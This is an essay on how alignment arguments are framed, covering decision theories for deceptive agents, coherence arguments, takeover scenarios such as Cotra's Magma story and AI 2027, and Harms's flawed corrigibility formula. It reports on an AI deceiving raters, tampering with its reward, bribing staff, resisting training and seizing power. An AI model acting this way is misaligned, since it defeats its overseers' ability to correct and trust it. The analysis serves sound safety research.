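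In one of the post's test problems, an agent can't tell whether it is in training or in use. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game, while cooperating takes the agent on to the next stage. Defecting in use earns 4, and cooperating to the end earns 0. A deceptive agent would like to cooperate in training and defect afterwards, but this one has to defect with the same probability, d, at both stages. With one round of each, its expected utility is d + 4d(1 − d), which is highest when d is 5/8. (The post gives 1/3, which is the answer to the standard version of the puzzle, with different payoffs.) The agent therefore sometimes passes its training and defects in use. An LCDT agent assumes that nothing it does in training can influence the overseer. Only the payoff in use affects its choice, so it always defects, including in training, where its developers can catch it.

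Shimi and Hubinger concede that an LCDT agent couldn't even ask a person to open a door, because it wouldn't expect the request to make any difference. They hoped to use such agents to simulate other reasoners instead. LCDT also needs a model that labels which parts of the world are agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of parts and labels none of them an agent, LCDT has no link to cut, and the LCDT agent may deceive that person after all.

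Joe Collman found a deeper problem by imagining a man flying a kite. An LCDT agent can burn the kite, but has to assume that its act won't affect what the man does next. It might then be 99% sure that the kite no longer exists and 80% sure that the man is still flying it. An act can change which options a person has, and it isn't clear what the agent should believe about those options. This problem is easy to miss in a diagram, where cutting the link between two decisions looks straightforward.

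Hubinger was willing to accept the contradiction, since it arises only while the agent is choosing and doesn't affect how the agent learns about the world. He asked what bad things such an agent would do. Collman suggested it could delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes its future self will produce the same output regardless. Another commenter noted that the model would still score every act, though perhaps strangely, and the man would go through the motions of flying an invisible kite.

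The comments also describe a way around the theory. Suppose a woman is about to press button A, and the agent swaps the wires behind A and B. This changes what her choice does without influencing the choice itself. Shimi's answer offers a weaker guarantee than "never deceives": the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, so an overseer could spot it.

### Drawing the choice of theory

LCDT at least has a definition that critics can attack. MacDermott and colleagues do something similar for the older theories, by drawing each decision problem as a diagram with an extra point for the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the rule influences both the decision and the prediction. The theories then differ in what they do to the diagram:

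- EDT treats the decision as news. The decision is evidence about the rule, and the rule is evidence about the prediction.
- CDT sets the decision from outside and cuts its link to the rule, so the decision carries no news about the prediction.
- FDT sets the rule itself, which changes the decision and the prediction together.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the person can see whether the million is in the box, and the predictor puts it there only if he expects her to take only that box when she sees the money.

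| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Game against an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

EDT and FDT recommend different choices in the transparent version. Once the person has seen the money, her choice is no longer evidence about it, so EDT takes both boxes. FDT still takes one, because it chooses the rule as if she hadn't looked yet. One sentence of the paper says CDT takes one box in this version, which contradicts the table. This is evidently a slip, since the formula gives $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for both when the million is visible.

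Even with an exact diagram, the person drawing it has to decide what depends on what. For the game against a copy, MacDermott and colleagues need two versions. In one, changing the agent's rule leaves its copy's rule alone. In the other, both rules come from the same source code, so changing one changes the other. FDT needs the second version, but MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet specify, even in principle, how to discover such "logical" effects by observation and experiment. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) reports that decision theorists tend to use causal diagrams as informal aids. It proposes replacing them with a formal model of structural equations, which would force authors to state what each variable depends on.

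Training can also push a system towards one theory without anybody choosing it. Suppose two copies play the computing-time game repeatedly, each sharing at random with the same probability p. Once p is fixed, one copy's choice is no evidence of the other's, so on average taking earns 1 + 3p and sharing earns 3p, the same figures CDT gives. If training strengthens whichever act earns more, p falls until both copies always take and each gets 1, although always sharing would have given each 3.

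MacDermott and colleagues cite *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), by Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse, on how training influences a system's decision theory. The paper studies agents that learn a value for each act. It proves that, under certain conditions, such an agent can settle on a policy only if every act it uses is best for an agent already following that policy. Always sharing fails this test, because a copy whose partner always shares would get 4 by taking.

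### Trading in circles

An agent that makes several choices in a row also needs a rule about whether its past choices should affect later ones. Arguments can leave this rule out too, and the main argument for expecting advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility often does.

Alignment writers use the term "coherence argument" for the argument that an agent with inconsistent preferences will suffer avoidable losses, so a capable agent will make its preferences consistent. The usual illustration is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap to something it prefers. If it starts with C, it will swap C for B, B for A and A for C, paying three pennies to end up with what it had at the start.

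A less obvious case involves an agent that can't rank two options. A woman has a job offer in Oslo (A). She prefers it to the same job with $1,000 less pay (A−), but she can't rank either against a job in Lisbon (B). Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference because someone indifferent between Oslo and Lisbon would choose Oslo if it paid a dollar more.

A recruiter offers to swap A for B. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may agree. He then offers to swap B for A−, and again she may agree. If she makes both swaps, she has given up the Oslo job for the same job with less pay.

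Written as A → B → A−, this looks like a proof that gaps in an agent's preferences leave it open to loss, but the notation leaves out the agent's rule for choosing over time. She would accept the last swap only if she ignored what she had already turned down. If she follows the rule "never take anything worse than an option I gave up", she refuses A−, because she gave up A, and keeps the Lisbon job. Her preferences and the offers are the same whether or not she follows this rule.

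Many writers on AI safety had claimed that theorems prove an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy (one worse than some available alternative) unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley (2023) argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorems exist. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then some utility function represents them. One of these axioms, Completeness, rules out preferential gaps, but the theorem doesn't prove that anything bad happens to an agent that violates it. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that, but they rely on substantive assumptions that can be false.

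One critic proposed to fill the gap in the money pump by swapping the goods himself. Whenever the agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete the pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. This works only on an agent that ignores its past, so the proposal assumes what Thornley questioned.

Other critics asked whether the woman's rule just means that she comes to prefer Lisbon to A−, since she always keeps Lisbon after giving up the better Oslo offer. One reply is that her behaviour still shows the gap, because she might take either Lisbon or A− if she is offered the two without having turned down anything better.

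A critic can then say that she really ranks whole histories of offers, not jobs, and that on this description she does maximise a utility function. The problem is that redescribing her preferences in this way always works. Someone who pays to trade vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if she cares about flavours, but she may be getting exactly what she wants if she cares about the sequence of trades. An argument can't be used to predict what an agent will do unless it specifies what the agent's preferences are about.

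Some philosophers defend Completeness. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, finds the money pump for it compelling and concludes that rationality requires it. But Thornley distinguishes this from what writers on AI safety usually want to show, which is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axiom. Even if it is irrational for an agent's preferences to depend on what it has turned down, engineers might be able to build a machine whose preferences do. Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to make agents that won't give up anything to avoid shutdown.

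Thornley seems to be right that the usual statement of the argument leaves out a premise. The premise may still be true of future systems, since training might well favour agents without gaps in their preferences. But even a successful coherence argument wouldn't settle whether an agent should follow CDT or EDT. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given, while CDT and EDT can assign different probabilities to the outcomes of the same act.

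### Would an AI protect its decision theory?

Many researchers worry that an AI system with a long-term goal would resist training that would change its goal, because the changed system would no longer pursue the original one. An argument from 2025 applies the same reasoning to decision theories. Suppose a system has a long-term goal, uses CDT, and knows that training will turn it into an EDT system. By CDT's standards, an EDT system will sometimes choose badly and achieve less of the goal. The CDT system therefore has a reason to resist the training, or to pretend that the training has already worked.

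If that is right, giving a system good goals isn't enough. It might still make deals that people consider pointless with distant agents it can't communicate with, relying only on the similarity between their reasoning and its own. Or it might refuse deals that people consider important. The argument's proponents expect this kind of resistance to appear later in training than goal protection, because it requires more sophisticated reasoning.

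But the argument works only if the system would rate the new theory as worse, and CDT agents often wouldn't. MacDermott and colleagues consider the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. A CDT or EDT agent can expect about $11,000, or about $990,000 if it can bind itself beforehand to take one box whenever it sees the million. Either kind of agent would therefore accept the restriction.

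Whether CDT recommends rewriting itself also depends on when the copy is made. Suppose a CDT system learns that engineers will copy it tomorrow and put both copies on the same computer. If it rewrites itself today to share with its copies, the rewrite causes both to share, and each gets 3 instead of 1, so CDT recommends the rewrite. If the engineers made the other copy yesterday, the rewrite would not affect that copy, which will take more whatever happens. The system would then get 0 instead of 1 by rewriting itself, so CDT recommends staying as it is.

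## What can a detailed scenario leave unsaid?

A scenario has to settle details that an abstract argument can leave open, such as where a system runs, what goals it has and how it makes decisions. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written, though readers often judge the more detailed story to be more likely.

### Why details make a forecast more convincing

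In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983).

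This is an example of the conjunction fallacy. The second figure should have been no higher than the first, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break in relations, whereas the first group had to think of one themselves. No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted himself, but the second group gave the more specific prediction over three times the probability.

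People make this error less often when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second. When the question was how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), who replicated a later study of this remedy, found that asking for counts doesn't eliminate the error. Still, a reader can easily picture 100 futures and ask how many of them contain each step of a scenario.

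### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each step's chance is 80%, the total falls to about 11%. A reader could therefore find every step believable and still have good reason to think the whole scenario probably won't happen.

This arithmetic can also make a scenario look less likely than it is. If a reader gives each step 90% in isolation, multiplying is a mistake unless the steps are independent. All ten might fail for the same reason, such as a halt in AI progress. Each later step might then be 99% likely once the earlier ones have happened, and the chance of the whole sequence would be 0.9 × 0.99⁹, or about 82%. Yudkowsky describes a related error, the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people split a claim into many stages, give each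 too low a probability, and end up with a tiny probability for the whole claim.

A scenario may also stand for many routes to the same outcome. If four independent routes each have an 11% chance of occurring, there is a 37% chance that at least one occurs. And if the author claims only that an outcome could happen, one coherent route is enough, as it was for Russell's toy MDP. Paul Christiano tests alignment proposals this way, using stories of how they could fail. Authors rarely state which of these claims their story is meant to support, so critics who multiply the probabilities of its steps may be answering a claim the author didn't make.

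### Readers absorbed in a story

Stories may also make readers less inclined to look for faults. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock used a questionnaire about imagery, emotion and attention to measure how absorbed people were in a story. In one experiment, they asked 69 people to circle any "false notes", passages that didn't ring true, and the more absorbed readers circled fewer. In their other experiments, absorbed readers' beliefs were closer to those the story implied, and labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

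Green and Brock measured absorption in the false-notes experiment but didn't control it, so the cause might run the other way, with readers finding it hard to become absorbed because they kept noticing false notes. Noticing a jarring passage is also different from noticing a gap in an argument. Van Laer and colleagues (2014) combined 132 results from 76 articles and found that more absorbed people tended to have fewer critical thoughts. But the overall effect of stories on beliefs is small. Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled experiments on narrative persuasion and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation between people.

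### A story with its assumptions listed

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on many different tasks and rewards it according to human ratings and automatic scores. Alex learns to do whatever earns the most reward, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". Usually that means being helpful, but it can also mean deceiving the raters when they won't notice. Eventually systems like Alex take over.

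Cotra states her main assumptions before the story starts: AI companies race to build more powerful systems, this training method is enough to produce systems that transform the world, and the companies make only basic efforts at safety. A reader who expects companies to slow down can therefore reject the first assumption without finding a fault in the plot.

The list was incomplete. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the piece, Cotra writes that the main story "implicitly" treated Alex's reward as always under the control of particular people. In fact the reward would be a number that Magma's servers calculate and store. Alex might edit the record of its actions before the raters saw it, change their website so that a thumbs-down counted as a thumbs-up, or bribe an employee. Cotra considers such behaviour more speculative than flattering or misleading the raters, partly because Magma would punish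 it heavily if discovered. But she thinks it adds to the case that Alex would play the training game, so omitting it, if anything, made her argument look weaker than she believed it was.

The appendices also describe evidence that would change Cotra's mind. Researchers would show that a model can do something, such as recognise red, and design training that should encourage it to use that ability, such as a reward for approaching red objects. They would then correctly predict another specific behaviour, such as approaching purple objects. Cotra would want many such successes in different domains, as evidence that people understand how training departs from simply producing whatever behaviour scores best. Few scenarios come with such a test, but this one is demanding, and she doubted that she could learn much from simple experiments on the models of 2022. She compared this to aliens experimenting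 on mice to find out whether humans would conquer their planet.

### Six stories about imitation

Some scenarios concern imitation learning, in which a system learns to predict what a person would do and then does it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter first object to all such takeover scenarios because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of one. Anyone who expects a good imitator to take over therefore needs to support every step of the argument. Cohen and Hutter rewrote six of these arguments as numbered steps and looked for the step that fails in each.

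One of the six comes from a work of fiction, Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* (2022). In their version, it goes roughly like this:

1. A system trained to imitate human writing comes to believe that its own recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI.
2. It continues the story in the way it expects such stories to go.
3. In such stories the AI takes over and humanity dies out, so that is what happens.

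Cohen and Hutter doubt step 1. The system's training data came from people on Earth, so the data doesn't favor the hypothesis that the system is inside a story, unless somebody deliberately sets it up that way. Even then, step 3 doesn't follow. The system is imitating a human author, and no human author knows how to take over the world. It would produce what an author would write, an outline of a takeover with the difficult parts missing, and typing that outline into a computer connected to the internet would not lead to a takeover.

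This gap is easy to miss in fiction, because an author can make anything happen by writing that it happened. The sentence "It found a flaw in the bank's software" can get a character into the bank even if the author couldn't find such a flaw, but a real system would need an actual one.

Cohen and Hutter reject the other five for different reasons:

| Source of the story | What happens in it | The step that Cohen and Hutter reject |
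|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A part of the system that directs its attention seizes resources in order to predict better | That this part would expect its choices to affect the outside world, when they had only ever affected a computation |
| Christiano, 2016 | The system suspects that scheming beings are sending it its data, and copies the "mistakes" they would make | That this is a simple enough explanation, when leaving out the beings gives a simpler one |
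| David Krueger, 2019 | The system learns to do tasks optimally instead of as a person would | That any human behaviour looks optimal, when nobody has ever seized the world to be sure of finishing a task |
| Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | A hidden planner imitates people during training and pursues its own goal afterwards | That the planner could stop training from altering it |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | To imitate human planning, the system must contain a planner, which plans to gain control | That anything would carry out the plan |

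Their criticism concerns how likely these stories are. Branwen thought his story was only plausible enough to discuss, and Christiano thought his was only possibly correct, so neither has to disagree with much of it. Hubinger's paper also claimed only that this kind of deception could happen. Cohen and Hutter accept that an example can establish that something is possible, but Hubinger's examples involved reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and people had applied them to imitation learning.

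The same caution applies to Cohen and Hutter's own conclusion. Their argument about pure imitators doesn't show that today's leading models are safe, because those models learn partly from human text and partly through reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter regard highly capable reinforcement learners that plan over the long term as a serious danger.

### AI 2027, a story with code attached

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a much longer scenario. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its coding in early 2027, and its AI systems improve themselves until they far surpass people at every mental task. China steals one of the models. After a whistleblower reveals signs that OpenBrain's systems have goals of their own, a committee votes on whether to slow down. The scenario has two endings, one in which OpenBrain doesn't slow down and its AI kills almost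 everyone with a bioweapon in 2030, and another in which OpenBrain slows down and humanity survives.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team wrote it partly because a scenario feels more real to people than an abstract argument. The team also published forecasts and the code for a simulation of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. They defined a superhuman coder as an AI that can do the work of a company's best programmers much faster and more cheaply.

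Part of the simulation extends measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The simulation started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. In one version, the horizon first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

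In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal (2025) shows that this makes the time horizon infinite in under four years. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to only 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't affect this total, so the curve would reach infinity on the same date even if today's systems could manage only tasks lasting a nanosecond. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number.

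The team replied briefly at the time and at length that December, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*:

| What titotal found | The team's reply |
|---|---|
| The curve reaches infinity on a date that doesn't depend on the starting horizon | Disputed: anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling |
| Run backwards, the model implies that AI was slowing research down a few years ago | Conceded: the code had a bug, and fixing it moves the median date nine months later |
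| The write-up describes fitting a curve to a benchmark, but the code never uses the curve | Partly conceded: the write-up was unclear, but adjusting the result by judgment was reasonable |
| The graph that the team shared with the public didn't come from the model | Conceded: the team later found that a second bug had also distorted the graph |

The bug in the second row was a small error in how the code estimated how much AI speeds up research. In the model, AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.1 and would speed it up by a factor of 8.5 once superhuman coders arrived. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of the two, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the gain above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. The code therefore made AI accelerate research much too early.

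titotal and the team disagreed about infinite horizons partly because they defined the term differently. An infinite horizon sounded to titotal like a task that would take a person forever. The team meant an AI that succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length that people can do. On that definition, a horizon that reaches infinity makes sense, and the team decided it should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than the original 45% weight. But this doesn't single out the team's curve. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points about equally well. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other reaches a horizon of a few months.

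The median date in this version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after corrections for errors found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller changes. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project still rejects the description "bad" because it considers a flawed model combined with intuition better than intuition alone. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's work but argues that titotal demands too close a fit to past data in several places.

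### How the forecasts have moved

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, also make overall forecasts that don't rely only on the model. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their median dates for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
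| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributes his change in July 2025 partly to corrections to the model. The forecasts then reversed direction. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were describing "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). It was unclear what horizon would amount to automated coding, and disagreements about the shape of the curve led to vastly different dates.

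In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on that measure. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

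This is a good result for the story's dates, but titotal's corrections could still be right. Fixing one mistake can move a forecast further from the truth if another mistake had been cancelling it out. The team's newer model was wrong too. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had assigned less than a 4% probability to a speed-up as large as the one the team now estimates. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

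### Which part let readers find the mistakes?

Readers could find the errors in titotal's list because the team had published its code, parameters and graphs. Someone who read only the story might have thought 2027 too early, but couldn't have discovered that the code took the wrong average. Even with the code published, the errors weren't easy to find. Hundreds of people had reviewed at least part of *AI 2027* before its release, but titotal's critique didn't appear until two months afterwards. *The practical value of flawed models* describes another reader who had examined the simulation earlier. That reader distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but missed how strange it was and many of the other problems.

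The narrative's dated predictions exposed different mistakes. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, when the best real score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue. The grading also found that time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the faulty graph shown to the public.

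Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors tried to write a happy ending to the story that would still work if solving alignment took longer than a few months, but had trouble writing anything realistic. They couldn't have learned this from the simulation, because it has no governments in it.

Neither the grading nor titotal's critique tested the most alarming part of the scenario, in which AI systems develop their own goals and kill people. The simulation estimates when capable systems will arrive but doesn't predict their goals. The team published a supplement on AI goals, but it grew out of a list of hypotheses and has no code to check. A reader impressed by the amount of published research could easily assume that the research supports every part of the story equally.

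### Probabilities, choices and borrowed motives

A story describes likely and unlikely events in the same way. In *AI 2027*, the AI systems come to value, as ends in themselves, things that are useful for almost any goal. Lifland said on AXRP that the team had put the chance of this outcome at perhaps 10% or 20%. He also said that once everyone defers to misaligned systems, disaster is "overdetermined", so the bioweapon is only one way it might happen. A reader can't tell from the story that the ending depends far more on the misalignment than on the bioweapon. A note beside each major step could give its probability and state whether the ending depends on it.

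Readers also see only the case that the author chose, and choosing the most likely event at every point doesn't solve this. Lifland imagines that each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. In any one month, most likely nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of three years without such an event is 0.97³⁶, or about 33%. A scenario with no extraordinary events would therefore probably be wrong too.

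The choice can also outlast the reasons for it. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 by the time they published. They left the date in the story because changing it would have taken a lot of work, whereas they could easily adjust the figures for computing power. The team thought 2027 was the most likely year and had said repeatedly that they were uncertain, but several newspapers later reported that they had been confident about it.

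Motives are harder to notice because readers supply them. Readers need no explanation for why a character called Alex is afraid of being caught, although nobody has shown that a trained network would have anything like that fear. Cohen and Hutter found a subtler case in the story of the hidden planner, which behaves well during training so that it can pursue its goal later. This makes sense only if the planner regards the system that people will use next month as itself. People take that for granted about their own futures, but Cohen and Hutter point out that a planner can compare the consequences of its actions without identifying with any part of the world. Anyone telling the story will call the system "it" before and after training, and so assume without saying so that the planner regards both as itself.

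## When has restating an alignment argument in another form exposed a mistake?

If each style hides certain mistakes, restating an argument in the other style should expose some of them. Two alignment researchers have described this happening in their own work. Max Harms wrote a formula for a safe AI system, then realised while working through a toy problem that a system following the formula would try to ruin the universe. Paul Christiano invented a story in which a training method fails, then examined the details more closely and found that the events were impossible.

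### A formula for power

Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. In 2024 he argued for "Corrigibility As Singular Target", abbreviated in the title of his overview, *0. CAST*. He said developers should aim for corrigibility alone, because a system with other goals as well might come to treat correction as an obstacle to them. He considered corrigibility a single, fairly simple property and tried to express it as a formula.

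The formula depended on a measure of how much power a person has. Harms wanted people to count as powerful when their actions make the world turn out the way they want. In his example, a queen has power over her diet if her servants bring her whatever she orders. If they instead ignore her orders, read her body language and serve her favourite dish, she eats just as well but has no power, because her orders don't affect what she is served.

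Harms measured a person's power as the difference between two averages. The first is how good the outcome is, by the standard of some set of values, when the person's action expresses those values. The second is how good it is by the same standard when the action expresses an unrelated set. If the person's actions don't affect the outcome, the averages are equal and the person's power is 0.

The full formula is long, but Harms shortened it by making two assumptions. One is that people's actions completely reveal the values behind them. The other is that the AI is strong enough to bring about any outcome it chooses. Power is then the average, over v and v′, of:

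v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))

Here v and v′ are two sets of values, drawn independently from a fixed range of possibilities. The function f describes how the AI behaves. It takes the person's actual values and the values that their action expresses, in that order, and returns an outcome. Putting v in front means judging that outcome by v.

Harms reasoned that the AI would score highest by being obedient. In the first term of the formula, the person's action expresses v, and the outcome is also judged by v, so the AI should do what the action indicates. In the subtracted term, the AI sees only v′, so it can't aim for an outcome that is bad by v in particular. If it stopped following people's actions, it might also lower the first term.

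### What happens when a request is sincere

Harms had overlooked that the AI can compare the two places. In the subtracted part, both places always hold the same values. In the first part, they match only when v and v′ are identical, and then the two parts cancel out. The AI can therefore behave arbitrarily badly whenever people ask for what they really want. Doing so never lowers its score, and raises it by shrinking the subtracted part.

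A small example shows the effect. (The numbers are invented and don't come from Harms.) A woman asks an AI to build either a park or a library on an empty plot. Her values are equally likely to be either of two sets. One assigns 1 to a park and 0 to a library, and the other assigns the reverse. Both assign −1 to destroying the town. An obedient AI builds whatever she asks for. A ruinous AI also builds what she asks for when her request doesn't match her values, but destroys the town when it does.

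| Standard for judging the outcome (v) | Her actual values (v′) | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Park | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| Library | Library | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| Park | Library | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Library | Park | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| **Average** | | **0.5** | **1** |

In the third row, the woman really wants a library. For the first part of the formula, she asks for a park, and both AIs build one, which is worth 1 by the standard of someone who wants a park. For the subtracted part, she asks for a library. The obedient AI builds it, which is worth 0 by the same standard, while the ruinous AI destroys the town, which is worth −1.

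Only the ruinous AI's behaviour gets the highest possible score of 1. The formula gives equal weight to requests that match her values and requests that don't, but people usually ask for what they want. The AI with the best score would therefore destroy the town almost every time anyone used it.

Harms wrote that, on a larger scale, the system could easily ruin things by making itself incorrigible and turning as much of the universe as it could into garbage. It might also torture people, since it would be looking for outcomes that most possible sets of values rate as terrible.

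### Three attempts at a formula

The obvious repair is to delete the subtracted part. This puts the obedient AI ahead, but it also removes the zero point that Harms had wanted. Two more AIs make the loss visible, one that reads the woman's mind and ignores her request, and one that always builds a park:

| What the AI does | Harms's formula | Without the subtracted part |
|---|---|---|
| Builds whatever she asks for | 0.5 | 1 |
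| Reads her mind and ignores her request | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always builds a park | 0 | 0.5 |
| Destroys the town when her request matches her values | 1 | 0 |

The mind-reader and the park-builder both leave her powerless. Harms's formula correctly gives them 0, whereas the shorter formula gives them half the maximum score. Harms also worried that, under the shorter formula, an AI given an ambiguous request may serve whichever values are most common among the possibilities. If most of those values favour gathering resources, the AI may gather them until she clarifies what she wants.

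An example with only two sets of values also makes the shorter formula look more reliable than it is. With 100 equally likely sets, each with its own favourite building, v and v′ match in only 1% of draws. The obedient AI still scores 1, but the ruinous one now scores 0.98. Harms pointed out in 2024 that developers could only train a system on an approximation of his measure, and an approximation could easily miss a difference of 0.02.

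Harms considered a second repair, which keeps the subtraction but replaces the person's actual values in the subtracted part with a third, unrelated set drawn for that purpose. The AI then can't tell which part of the formula it is in by checking whether the request matches the values. In the park and library example, the obedient AI scores 0.5 and the ruinous one 0.25, so this version seems to work.

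It stops working if we add two outcomes to the instance. Suppose the AI can build a slightly worse park by knocking down the town's existing library, or a slightly worse library by digging up the existing park. People who want a park rate the first outcome 0.9, and people who want a library rate it −1. The ratings are reversed for the second. An AI that answers every request by building what was asked for and destroying the other amenity scores 0.95, well above the obedient AI. This happens because the formula still subtracts the ratings of people with other values, so making the outcome worse for them raises the score.

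Spite also scores 0.95 on Harms's original formula. He partly noticed this problem in 2024, when he wrote that an AI could raise the measure by making worlds that suit one set of values look terrible to the others. He wasn't sure how worrying this was and said it needed more thought. A year later, he found the more serious flaw in the same part of the formula.

Harms rejected the second repair because it was too complicated, strayed too far from what "power" means, and kept the minus sign. He now advises extreme caution about subtracting anything meant to represent what people value. He wants to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale, and a note added to his overview says that it "failed catastrophically". He still thinks developers should aim for corrigibility, and his case for it was never based on the formula alone.

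He hasn't given up on formal work either. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (2026), he gives it a limited role in building today's systems but calls it extremely valuable for testing intuitions. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026) announces a $20,000 grant from his fund to two researchers who will try again to formalise corrigibility and will check their proofs with Lean, a proof-checking program.

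### The examples that didn't catch it

Harms had tried his formula on concrete cases from the start. In one, the queen values broccoli at −50, cake at 10 and pizza at 80, and orders her favourite 90% of the time. When her servants bring the right dish 70% of the time, the formula puts her power at about 31. Her power rises to about 57 if they never make a mistake, and falls to 0 if they ignore her orders and read her body language instead. All three results fit what Harms meant by power.

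A reader later asked in the comments why an AI wouldn't manipulate what people ask for. For instance, if pizza is the easiest dish to provide, the AI might make everyone order pizza. Harms put this case into the formula. Someone who orders pizza whatever their values are gets the same outcomes in both parts, so the parts cancel, the person's power is 0, and the AI gains nothing from the manipulation.

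The question was good and the answer was correct. The reader replied that the single-step version of the formula "actually looks fine to me now" and moved on to cases with several steps, even though an AI following the single-step version would ruin the universe.

Neither example could have exposed this flaw. In the pizza example, the AI always produces the same order, so it has no chance to treat sincere requests differently. The queen's servants do only what Harms made them do, and he didn't look for the behaviour that would score highest. Her menu also had no dish that everyone hates, so the servants couldn't have gained anything by serving one. Harms drew the value of each dish at random from the same range, so no dish was worse than the others on average. The park and library instance exposes the flaw because it includes ruin and compares AIs that can respond to a match.

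Harms says that none of the researchers who read his work seemed to notice the problem. He adds that few people had examined the mathematics and that, as far as he knows, nobody else at MIRI had checked it seriously. He came across the flaw himself in 2025 while working through a toy problem at another researcher's request.

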